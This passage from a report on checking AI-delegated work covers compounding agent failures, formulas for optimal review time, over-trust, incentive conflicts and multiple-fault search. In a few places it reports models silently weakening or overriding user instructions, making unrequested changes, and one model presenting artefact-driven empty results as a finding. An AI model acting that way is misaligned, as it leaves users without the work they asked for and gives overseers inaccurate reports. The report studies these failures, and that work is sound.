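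*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) appears at first to show that risk rises during a task rather than falls. The study tested nine models, most of them small or old by late 2026, on synthetic tasks in which each step depends on the one before. In one task, the model follows a chain and can see the next link only after inspecting the current one. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but with sixteen links none succeeded more than a third of the time. A constant risk per step fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Within long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

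The two results are probably compatible. Mittal's average includes the steps after a model's first error, and many of those will be wrong only because they build on that error. The table above shows only whether a first critical failure has happened yet. A model's work can therefore be worse late in a job even if the model is no more likely to make a new mistake there.

### When to check

Suppose a person saves a copy after every round trip but reviews GPT-5.4's work only after interaction 20. In 55% of runs, the work will contain at least one critical failure. To repair it, she has to go back to the last good copy and redo everything since. Most first failures come early, so in an average affected run she would redo 14 or 15 of the 20 interactions. If she reviewed the document after every four interactions, she would redo about three. These figures assume that she recognises the failure,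 and they leave out any new failures in the work she redoes.

She would then have to do five reviews instead of one. Adding just one review at the halfway point is a reasonable compromise, because 77% of the affected GPT-5.4 runs had their first critical failure by interaction 10. She would still need the final review, since 13% of all runs had their first critical failure after interaction 10.

An early review is also easier to do well. DELEGATE-52 can detect damage after 20 interactions only because the document is supposed to end up where it started, whereas a real ledger is supposed to change. After one edit, a reviewer can compare the ledger with the last version she approved and look for unintended changes. After 20 edits, she has to separate the unintended changes from all the ones she asked for.

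The falling risk seems to justify reviewing a document less often after several rounds only if the remaining edits resemble the earlier ones. If the treasurer has had eight uneventful months of sorting and converting and now wants the ledger reorganised by grant, she should probably check the reorganised file as carefully as a first draft. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, edits that restructured a whole document, by splitting and merging it or classifying its contents, did slightly more damage than local changes. Tasks that needed one type of operation averaged 94.0, and those that needed five averaged 82.6.

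Practitioners give similar advice. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that agents should save a plain file at each stage, recording what they did and what the next agent should do. Jess Lampe of Launch Consulting Group recommended expert review at critical stages. Mittal argues for checking individual steps wherever that takes little effort, since a run that has gone wrong may show no sign of it until the end. None of them measured how much time or money the extra checks take.

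### How far the result applies to systems in use

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with a simplified harness. Its loss figures match the paper's, at 19–34% over 20 interactions for strong models and under 1% for Python. But it points out that the benchmark didn't measure whether tasks were completed or users were satisfied, and that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. Laban likewise told IT Brew that the results "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction".

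This correction is fair, since a firm whose accounting software moves the entries, or whose staff read every edit, shouldn't expect to lose a quarter of its ledger. However, Microsoft sells such systems, and its notes contain no measurements of how much the safeguards help. The test was also easier than office work in some ways, because the documents were short and the instructions precise. Laban and colleagues expect longer files and vaguer requests to make the losses worse.

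*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) tested one safeguard, an automatic check followed by revision, on clinical notes for 250 patient encounters. When a leading model could revise each note after the check, the share that passed rose from 74.8% to 98.4%. But the model was revising the notes to pass that same check, so the rise is weak evidence about faults the check can't detect.

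*PatchWrite* (2026) limits a model to changing one line of a manuscript at a time and checks each change before keeping it. In a small test, this left the rest of the document intact, while rewriting a whole section damaged lines unrelated to the repair. Both methods produced a file that compiled every time, so compiling did not reveal the damage.

The models tested in DELEGATE-52 are now several generations old. The score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came 16 months later. Critical failures are therefore probably rarer in the models of late 2026.

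Newer models still make changes that nobody asked for. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting fixed 82% of faulty programs on the first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) later tested 15 models on 145 business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

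Both tests covered single pieces of work, so they can't show whether such changes build up. Overriding an instruction is a different failure from losing track of an entry, although a contract that a model has quietly softened at several stages would need the same kind of repair. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, the model admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment. A user can therefore often find out about an override by asking, but only if she already suspects one.

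## How much checking does a given error rate call for?

Checking takes time on every draft but is useful only when the draft contains a fault. Someone who delegates a lot of work has to decide how long to spend checking each piece before she knows whether it has a fault. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the best checking time for the simplest case, a draft with at most one fault.

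### A draft with at most one fault

Suppose the analyst from the earlier example now has a stack of financial briefs to review. Lijo's answer depends on four quantities:

- q, the error rate, which here is the chance that a brief contains a fault
- k, the average time it takes her to find a fault that is there
- R, the time it takes to repair a fault she has found
- c, the cost of an escaped fault, in minutes of somebody's time

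Lijo assumes, as in 1940s naval search theory, that each minute of searching has the same chance of finding a fault that is still hidden. The chance of finding a fault within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/k). If k is 5 minutes, she has a 63% chance of finding the fault in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15, but the chance never reaches 100%.

He also assumes that a repaired brief is sound, and that the analyst sets her checking time in advance and uses all of it, even if she finds the fault early. She counts the whole of c as a cost, even if someone else would pay it. On average, a brief then costs

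V + q × [(chance of finding the fault) × R + (chance of missing it) × c] minutes.

Another minute of checking costs a minute. If it turns up the fault, she pays R instead of c and saves c − R. At the start, a minute of looking has a chance of about q/k of finding something, so it is worth q(c − R)/k minutes. This is less than the minute it costs whenever q is below

q0 = k/(c − R).

Below this threshold she shouldn't check at all. Above it, she should continue until another minute is no longer worth its cost. After V minutes, the chance that the brief contains a fault she has missed is q × e^(−V/k). She should stop when this has fallen to q0, which happens at

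V = k ln(q/q0).

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so an escaped fault takes ten hours to sort out. The threshold error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. An error rate of 10% is 11.8 times the threshold and calls for 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12, minutes of checking.

| Error rate | Best checking time | Chance of finding a fault that is there | Escaped faults per 1,000 briefs |
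|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 |
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 8.5 |

At an error rate of 10%, each unchecked brief would lead to an average of 60 minutes of later trouble. With the best amount of checking, the average time lost falls to about 18 minutes per brief, including the checking, the repairs and the trouble from faults the checking misses.

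The right amount of checking depends as much on c, the hours lost to an escaped fault, as on the error rate. If an escaped fault loses a firm one hour instead of ten, the threshold rises to 10%, and a model that errs in one brief out of ten needs no checking. If it loses the firm a hundred hours, the same model calls for 24 minutes of checking. Few firms know c precisely, but a rough figure is good enough, because getting it wrong by a factor of two changes the best checking time by only about three and a half minutes.

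### A better language model saves time but lets through as many faults

The last column of the table shows that the number of escaped faults is the same at error rates from 30% down to 1%. The analyst stops checking when the chance of a remaining fault falls to 0.85%, a threshold that depends only on k, R and c. With a better language model, she starts closer to that threshold and reaches it sooner. Escapes fall only when the error rate is below 0.85%, and at that point she doesn't check at all.

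So a firm that buys a better model and changes nothing else should expect to get its briefs sooner, but with no fewer faults. To reduce the faults as well, it could make checking quicker, for example by linking each figure to its line in the filing. If this halved k to 2.5 minutes, the threshold and the number of escaped faults would also halve. At an error rate of 10%, checking would take 8 minutes instead of 12. At 1%, she would check for about two minutes instead of one, because she would find more faults in each minute.

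The logarithm also makes accuracy scores a poor guide to how much checking time a new model will save. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% saves 11.5 minutes of checking per brief, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% saves another 11.5, although the score rises by less than one point. The second saving exists only if the threshold is below 0.1%, which in this example means that an escaped fault causes a loss of more than about 83 hours.

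Lijo's analyst does not use the time she saves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who has a fixed number of hours and can divide them among as many jobs as she likes. In this model, a better AI always raises the number of jobs that succeed, provided the worker judges its ability correctly. But the formulas also imply that with a better AI, a larger share of her jobs will fail.

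For example, suppose a worker needs an hour to set up each job, and another hour of work gives her a 63% chance of getting it right. Working alone, she gets the most jobs right by spending 69 minutes on each after setup, and 32% fail. If an AI gets a fifth of the jobs right on its own, her best time falls to 49 minutes, and 36% fail. She still gets 12% more jobs right in the same total time because she attempts more of them. The model counts no loss from a failed job beyond the missing reward, so it suits work where failures do little harm.

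### Trusting a model too much

These results assume that the person knows the error rate. Over-trust means acting as if the model errs less often than it does. If the analyst believes that 1% of the briefs contain a fault when 10% do, she will check each one for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes. She saves about 12 minutes per brief, including the time she no longer spends on repairs. But 8.5% of the briefs now go out with a fault, up from 0.85%, and the extra faults lose her an average of 46 minutes per brief. Overall she loses 33.5 minutes per brief, though a manager who only recorded her hours would think she had become more productive.

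The general formula is short. If she underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, her checking time falls by k ln m. She stops when the chance of a remaining fault is m × q0 instead of q0, so m times as many faults escape. Each extra one costs c − R more than it would have if she had found it, and since q0 × (c − R) equals k, the extra faults cost k(m − 1). The net loss is

k(m − 1 − ln m).

Under-trust follows the same formula with m below 1.

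| Size of the misjudgement | Loss per brief from over-trust | Loss per brief from under-trust |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.5 min | 1.0 min |
| Factor of 5 | 12.0 min | 4.0 min |
| Factor of 10 | 33.5 min | 7.0 min |

Over-trust loses more time than under-trust because it multiplies the number of faults that escape, while under-trust only adds minutes of checking. Someone who thinks the model is ten times worse than it is spends another 11.5 minutes on each brief and recovers some of that by catching a few more faults. When someone thinks the model is better than it is, the loss grows almost in proportion to the size of the misjudgment until they stop checking altogether. At an error rate of 10%, it can't exceed about 42 minutes, which is the loss from never checking.

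A person needs only a rough estimate of the error rate, because being wrong by a factor of two hardly matters. Being wrong by a factor of ten does matter, and it is an easy mistake to make because current models' error rates vary so much between types of work. If in doubt, she should assume the higher rate.

Qi and Wang find a similar asymmetry. In their model, a worker who thinks the AI gets half the jobs right by itself, when it really gets a fifth right, stops checking and correcting altogether. As a result, 80% of the jobs fail, and she has 37% fewer successes than she would without AI. They prove that when people overrate an AI badly enough, improving it lowers total output over some range, because people's effort falls faster than the AI improves. If people underrate the AI, output still rises as it improves, but more slowly.

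### What changes with the detection curve

Real checking may not follow the exponential curve. If some faults are obvious and others are buried in footnotes, the analyst will find the obvious ones early and the rest more and more slowly. If she first has to learn how the filings are laid out, she will find few faults at the start and more later.

When Lijo tried a curve of each kind, the best checking time no longer rose linearly with the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of faults that escaped was no longer constant, as they had been in his earlier results. The escape rates below are for his example, using the same curves and a time scale of five minutes. The second row keeps the exponential curve but lets the analyst stop as soon as she finds a fault.

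| How checking finds faults | Escapes at a 2% error rate | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| Exponential, stopping at the first fault found | 0.84% | 0.77% | 0.60% |
| Fast at first, then slower | 1.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Slow at first, then faster | 0.31% | 0.22% | 0.19% |

With a better model, the number of faults that escape checking may fall, stay the same or rise slightly. In every row, it falls by much less than the error rate, if at all, because people check a better model's work less. This weaker claim seems safer to rely on than the claim that the number stays exactly the same.

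The result about over-trust is more robust. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a person who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer or lets fewer faults through than one who knows it. In 11 of his 12 simulated comparisons with other curves, over-trust made the work faster and worse, and in the other it changed nothing. The exact size of the loss depends on the exponential curve.

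Some checking also has an end. At two minutes each, verifying the twelve figures in the earlier brief takes 24 minutes. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of them, every two minutes of checking is worth the same, so the analyst should check either all the figures or none. With the same costs as before, she should check them all when the error rate is above about 4%. Nothing then escapes, whereas at an error rate of 3% every fault does. (Briefs with several faults need a different calculation.)

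### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI that reviewed another AI's drafts, rather than on people. This let him set the true error rate and tell the reviewer whatever he liked about it.

Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the drafts, which gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The figures came from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data was collected. Lijo then put one wrong figure into some of the drafts, such as one from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole draft. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check would take 27 minutes, which is 4.5% of 10 hours, so it was worth doing if more than 4.5% of drafts contained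 an error.

When Lijo fixed the number of lookups in advance, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. One lookup therefore caught much more than a ninth of what nine lookups caught, which is consistent with diminishing returns.

In the next part, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. It checked more as the rate rose, as the theory predicts, but in 96% of its 120 reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and from 10% upwards it always did. One lookup would have been slightly better than none or all nine at the two lower rates, by less than a minute per draft at 2% and about four minutes at 5%.

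To test over-trust, Lijo used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it checked every draft and caught every wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it made none. It missed nine of the 12 planted errors, so 22.5% of the briefs would have reached the client with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, understating the error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later trouble per draft.

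The reviewer was just as careful with the lines it did look up. In 20 cases it looked at a line that showed the figure was wrong, and it corrected the figure every time. All the errors that got through came from reviews that never looked at such a line. Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference, since 26 of 40 reviews called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

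The experiment supports the prediction that over-trust makes work faster and worse, at least for this one reviewer. It is much weaker evidence on whether the escape rate stays constant. No errors escaped at error rates of 10% or more because a full check of nine lines always found the error, whereas the theory assumes that a search is never complete. The errors were also planted, since Haiku made none of its own in 140 briefs. The reviewer had a written statement of its costs, which few people have at work.

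Some evidence suggests that people also check less when they expect an AI to be right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Overall, though, they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. People can evidently check less without trusting the AI too much.

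In an older field experiment, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and did worse than those with the weaker one. In Lijo's basic model, people who know the AI's error rate should check less when the AI is better, but their work shouldn't get worse. The recruiters may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have had little to lose from a bad recommendation.

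### When the worker's best choice hurts the employer

Lijo assumes that the person who checks considers all the harm from a missed error, but an employee often bears only a small part of it. Suppose a wrong figure loses the firm 600 minutes but loses the analyst only an awkward hour. Her threshold for checking is then a 10% error rate, while the firm's is 0.85%. At error rates between the two, the firm wants her to check, but she has no reason of her own to do so.

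*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this conflict into a model in which the worker also decides whether to use the AI at all. She can do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result (assistant use), or delegate it and use the result unchecked (autonomous use). If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She weighs her stake in the outcome against her effort. Her employer has more at stake and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

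In the paper's main example, a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to the employer, who bears 30% of her effort cost. Unchecked delegation lowers the chance of success by 10 points, which costs her 1.4 units and the employer 2.6. If a task takes her 2.5 units of effort by hand, she comes out 1.1 ahead by delegating it unchecked. The employer gains 0.75 from her saved effort but loses 2.6, so it ends up 1.85 worse off even though she knows exactly how often the AI errs and has made no mistake.

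Whether she checks depends on how good she is at catching the AI's errors. If her best effort would catch only 23% of them, she is better off not checking. If it would catch half, she will put in about two thirds of her best effort and catch 40%. The success rate then rises slightly above 75%, and the employer gains about 0.6 compared with having no AI. Giving the same AI to two employees who are equally fast by hand can therefore help the firm with one and hurt it with the other.

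Huang and colleagues also explain why a worker can switch suddenly from doing every task herself to delegating them all. For any given amount of checking, each task she delegates brings her the same gain or loss, so she should delegate every task if it is a gain and none if it is a loss. Suppose a faster worker needs only 1 unit of effort per task. She does everything by hand if her best effort at checking would catch less than about 41% of the AI's errors. Just above that point, she delegates everything and checks with three quarters of her full effort.

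When a slight improvement in her ability to check leads her to switch, she is no better or worse off at that moment. But her success rate falls from 75% to about 74%, and the employer loses about 0.2 units.

The suddenness depends partly on the assumption that every delegated task is worth the same. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grew faster as the worker delegated more, workers near the boundary delegated only some of their work. The harm to the employer shrank there but didn't disappear.

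A more accurate AI can make the problem worse. Suppose a fast worker can catch only a sixth of the AI's errors, even with full effort. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she works by hand, because she would lose 1.4 units by delegating and save only 1. If the AI improves to 70%, she would lose only 0.7 by delegating, so she hands over everything unchecked. Her success rate drops from 75% to 70%, and the employer loses 1 unit per task. If she believes the AI has improved to 70% but it hasn't, she still delegates everything unchecked, and the employer loses 2.3 units per task.

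Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the effects visible, so the values don't show how common such losses are. They also fitted the model to one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays, but only to illustrate the method. The clinician got 17 cases fully right alone and 15 with the AI's output, a difference too small to mean much.

An employer could respond by paying for accuracy, but this gets expensive as models improve. If an AI errs in 10% of tasks, careful checking can raise accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. If it errs in 0.1%, checking can add at most 0.1 points, so a bonus for each correct result would have to be a hundred times larger to reward the same effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that any payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem to some degree, since the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit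 as errors become rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, says that a firm might reasonably prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of the tasks and paying the checker a bonus for each one she corrects. Her incentive to check then depends on how many errors the employer plants and how much it pays, rather than on how often the AI fails. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to recognise them. Huang and colleagues consider rewarding checking directly where the employer can observe it. In their example, this led more workers to check and reduced the harm from unchecked delegation. Either scheme is worth paying for only while the error rate is above the firm's own threshold, and the firm has to audit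 many drafts to find out whether it is.

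## What changes when one task contains several faults?

Lijo's model of checking allows at most one fault per draft, but a bad draft often has several, and it matters how faults are spread across drafts. Suppose two language models each write 100 financial briefs, with an average of one fault per brief.

The first model's faults fall independently, so finding one in a brief doesn't make another more likely. The number of faults per brief then follows a Poisson distribution. About 37% of the briefs have no fault (e^(−1)), another 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. The second model gets nine briefs out of ten right and puts ten faults in the tenth. Its error rate is 10%, against 63% for the first model, but the reviewing analyst has 100 faults to find in either batch.

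### Finding the bad briefs and clearing them

Most briefs from the first model need a small repair, and the analyst can't safely skip any. Ninety of the second model's briefs need no repair, and her main problem is finding the other ten.

A spot check works well when several faults are scattered through a brief. A reviewer who reads a random fifth of the brief has only a 20% chance of coming across a lone fault. With ten scattered faults, she has an 11% chance (0.8^10) of missing them all, and so an 89% chance of coming across at least one.

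Suppose she reads a fifth of every brief, recognises every fault she reads, and reads the rest of a brief only if she has found a fault. In the second batch, she catches 89 of the 100 faults while reading 27% of the text. In the first, she catches 35 faults while reading 35% of the text, which is no better than reading the same share of the text at random, because the faults are independent and finding one is no evidence that there are others nearby.

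The 89% also depends on where the faults are. If all ten are in one table and she reads a single continuous section, her chance of seeing any of them drops back to roughly 20%.

A brief with many faults is harder to clear, though. A reviewer who reads everything and finds each fault with probability 0.9 clears a brief with one fault 90% of the time, a brief with five faults 59% of the time, and a brief with ten faults only 35% of the time.

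| Per 100 briefs | Faults fall independently | Ten faults in every tenth brief |
|---|---|---|
| Clean before review | 37 | 90 |
| Clean after a full review | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| Faults that escape a full review | 10 | 10 |
| Faults caught by the spot check and follow-up | 35 | 89 |

The analyst misses one fault in ten in both batches, so the same number remain after a full review. But her review fully corrects most of the first model's faulty briefs and only about a third of the second's. If a client rejects any brief with a wrong figure, she has read a hundred of the second model's briefs, ninety of them already sound, to save three or four.

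Real models fall between these extremes. On HANDBOOK.md, only about 13% of GPT-5.5's failed attempts missed just one criterion, so finding one fault in its work is a good reason to look for more.

### The best checking time for several faults

Lijo's formula for the best checking time extends easily to several faults. The extension is a derivation made here, not a result from Lijo, and it rests on these assumptions:

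- The brief contains m faults on average, and the analyst knows m. (In the over-trust formula, m stood for the size of a misjudgement.)
- She looks for all the faults at once and takes k minutes on average to find any particular one. Finding one doesn't affect her chance of finding another.
- Each fault she finds takes R minutes to repair, and the repair is sound. Each one that escapes costs c minutes, whatever happens with the others.
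- She sets her checking time, V, in advance.

The chance that a given fault is still hidden after V minutes is e^(−V/k), so a brief costs on average

V + m × [(1 − e^(−V/k)) × R + e^(−V/k) × c] minutes.

Another minute of checking finds about m × e^(−V/k)/k more faults, and each one saves c − R minutes. She should stop when that saving falls to one minute, which happens at

V = k ln(m(c − R)/k).

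If m is below k/(c − R), she shouldn't check at all. The table again uses k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600.

| Average faults per brief | Best checking time | Repair time | Escaped faults per 1,000 briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 min | 1 min | 8.5 |
| 1 | 24 min | 10 min | 8.5 |
| 5 | 32 min | 50 min | 8.5 |
| 10 | 35 min | 100 min | 8.5 |

Going from one fault to five adds only 8 minutes of checking, because the same reading can turn up any of them, but it adds 40 minutes of repair, because each fault needs its own fix. With five faults, checking and repair take a total of 82 minutes. Lijo's example brief takes 90 minutes to write by hand, so a draft with five faults saves very little time, and starting again may be better.

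The formula contains only the average number of faults, so it gives 24 minutes per brief for both batches above, despite their differences. This follows from two of the assumptions: that every escaped fault has a separate cost, and that the analyst can't change her plan once she starts.

Sometimes one missed fault spoils the whole brief. The client loses confidence in the work at the first wrong figure, and further wrong figures do no more harm. The expected harm then depends on the chance that the analyst has found every fault.

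| Minutes of checking | All found, if there is one fault | Five faults | Ten faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 86% | 48% | 23% |
| 15 | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 20 | 98% | 91% | 83% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 99% | 98% |

A quick check of a brief with five faults does almost no good if any one missed fault spoils the whole brief. Five minutes of checking would remove 63% of the expected harm if each fault did its harm separately, but here it leaves a 90% chance that the brief is still spoiled.

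With ten hours at stake, the best checking time is nearly the same whether the faults cause separate losses or one shared loss, because after half an hour of checking it is very unlikely that two faults are still hidden. At lower stakes the difference is large. If five escaped faults would each cause a separate hour of trouble, preventing those five hours easily justifies about 20 minutes of checking and 49 of repair. If the five together would cause only one hour of trouble, nearly 70 minutes of checking and repair isn't worth it.

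In the batch where bad briefs have ten faults each, the analyst can save time by responding to what she finds. The first fault in a bad brief turns up after half a minute on average. If she has found nothing after 3.6 minutes, the chance that the brief is bad has fallen from 10% to less than 0.01%, and she should stop. If she finds a fault, she knows there are nine more and keeps searching until she has them all, which takes about another 14 minutes. Her average checking time falls from 24 minutes per brief to under five, and she misses fewer than one fault per thousand briefs, instead of 8.5.

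These savings are an upper limit, since no real analyst knows that faults come in tens. In the batch with independent faults, adjusting her checking to what she finds doesn't help the analyst, because the number of faults she has found doesn't indicate how many are left. The best plan is still to spend 24 minutes on every brief.

A firm that wants to use short checks therefore needs to know its model's error spread. It can learn this from an audit if the auditor records how many faults each brief has, not just whether it passed.

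### One wrong premise with many symptoms

Several faults in one task often come from a single mistake, although this report has so far treated each fault as separate. If the model takes all three debt figures from last year's column, those figures are wrong, and the ranking of the companies and the paragraph explaining it may be wrong too. Lijo lists as a limitation of his model that real checking finds defects in batches. There seems to be no good measurement of how often faults in AI drafts share a cause, so most of what follows is reasoning rather than evidence.

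Work can be much easier to review when its faults share a cause. Suppose five faults come from one wrong premise, any of them is enough to reveal it, and one ten-minute correction repairs them all. The analyst needs to find only one of the five, which takes one minute on average instead of five. Even if missing all five would waste 3,000 minutes, the best checking time is about 8 minutes rather than 32, and the repair takes 10 minutes rather than 50. If she has a 90% chance of finding the cause, she has the same chance of removing all the resulting faults from the brief, however many there are.

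All this depends on her recognising the cause. If she only corrects one stale debt figure, she leaves the cause in place, along with any other errors it produced. Tracing the wrong number to its source and checking the other numbers from that source takes little time.

Faults with a shared cause can also be harder to notice. Independent mistakes tend to contradict each other, so a total doesn't add up or the text disagrees with the table. Figures that all come from last year's filings are consistent with each other. An analyst who reads only for consistency may miss all of them, even if she rereads the brief three times, and her chance of finding each fault is then close to zero instead of 0.9. Checking one figure against its source would reveal the problem.

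In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra's own runs came back empty because the answer limit was low, and the model presented them as a finding. A reviewer who corrected only the wording of that finding would have left the low limit in place.

### Counting faults and weighing them

Faults also differ in severity. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers. They confirmed 263, more than four per paper, but marked only 86 as more substantive. The papers probably contain more mistakes, since the checker found only 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted.

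The formula above can account for severity if the analyst takes the time she would lose to each fault, subtracts the time needed to repair it, and adds up the results. Suppose a brief has one fault that would lose her ten hours and four that would lose her 15 minutes each. The four small faults add ten seconds to the best checking time. Repairing all four would take 40 minutes and save an hour, a net saving of only 20 minutes.

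A model that leaves five small faults in every brief may need less checking than one that leaves one serious fault in every other brief. The first model will look much worse in a fault count and be more tiring to work with, because the analyst spends her time on repairs that barely matter.

The AI checker and the human reviewers also disagreed somewhat about which faults were serious. Of the confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as more substantive and the reviewers chose 86, with 62 in common. A firm that fixed only the mistakes the checker marked would have left 24 that the reviewers considered important.

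### Missing the second fault after finding the first

The derivation assumes that finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding the next, which is often false for medical images. Radiologists have known since the 1960s that someone who has found one abnormality becomes more likely to miss another in the same image. They call this "satisfaction of search". Psychologists have found the same effect in simple laboratory tasks and call it "subsequent search misses". According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), the effect may account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology.

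Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, measured the effect with a game. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked 60 people without medical training to click on every face they could find. Some pictures contained an obvious face, some a faint one, and some both. Each person saw only one version of a picture, and the versions were otherwise identical, so any difference in how often people found the faint face had to be caused by the obvious one.

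People found the faint face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when an obvious face was also there. Among 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%. That sample is small, and Hollingworth and colleagues treat the result as supplementary, but expertise didn't eliminate the drop.

If the two searches had been independent, the untrained group would have found both faces in about 55% of the pictures that had two, and the radiologists would have found both in about 66%. Each group actually found both in 47%.

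This happened at least partly because people stopped searching too early. When the untrained group missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was alone, but only 12.8 seconds if they had found the obvious face. People who usually searched longer after finding one face also found more of the faint faces and showed a smaller effect.

Early stopping explains only part of the problem. Adamo and colleagues describe a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Their review discusses two other causes. Finding one item may use up attention and memory, or it may prepare people to see more of the same kind of thing. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when they were similar to the first, such as two guns.

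Some early studies exaggerated the effect because they didn't account for the difficulty of the targets. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so the second is usually harder and they would have missed it more often anyway. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this and still found the effect. Untrained people who had found the obvious face then found the faint one 46.2% of the time, compared with the 55.4% expected if the first find made no difference. For radiologists, the figures were 47.4% and 66.3%.

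The remedies have a mixed record. Adamo and colleagues report that injecting a dye to make abnormalities stand out led to more missed second abnormalities, possibly because it drew attention to the bright areas. Computer markings on suspicious areas made no difference in one study. Removing the first target from the display after someone found it did help in the laboratory. Radiologists who described their search aloud also missed fewer second abnormalities.

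Nobody appears to have tested whether people miss further faults in an AI draft after finding one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a related study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but the paper gives no breakdown by whether they had already caught one. Lijo's study couldn't test this because he planted at most one wrong figure in each draft and used an AI reviewer. A proper test could copy the forest experiment by giving different people the same draft with an obvious fault, a subtle fault or both.

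The effect might be weaker in text than in images, because a reader moves through a document in order and has a natural place to stop. It might also be stronger, because repairing a fault takes far longer than clicking on a face and interrupts the reading. Until somebody tests this, it seems sensible for the analyst to correct the faults she finds and then reread the corrected version from the top, which resembles the remedy that worked in the laboratory. She should look especially for kinds of fault other than those she has just fixed.

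### Estimating the faults that are left

After a review, the analyst knows how many faults she has found but not how many remain. A second reviewer can help her estimate this using capture–recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, then catch another sample. If half the fish in the second sample have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. Software engineers have used this method on inspections since 1992, according to *Capture Recapture in Software Inspections after 10 Years Research*.

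Suppose two analysts check the same long due-diligence report without talking to each other. One finds ten faults and the other finds eight, and five faults are on both lists. The second analyst found five of the first one's ten, so she probably finds about half of all faults. If her eight are half, the report contains 16. The general formula is

estimated total = (faults on the first list × faults on the second list) / faults on both lists.

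Together, the analysts have found 13 different faults (10 + 8 − 5), so about three remain. With numbers this small, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives an estimated total of 15.5 faults here, and it still produces an answer when the lists share no faults.

That answer can be useless, though. In a case described in *Context Engineering* (2026), one review found no faults and the other found 12. Chapman's formula then gives a total of exactly 12, which implies that none are left, even though the first review had shown no ability to find faults.

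The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. The second assumption is usually wrong. Both reviewers find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, so their lists overlap a lot and the estimate is too low.

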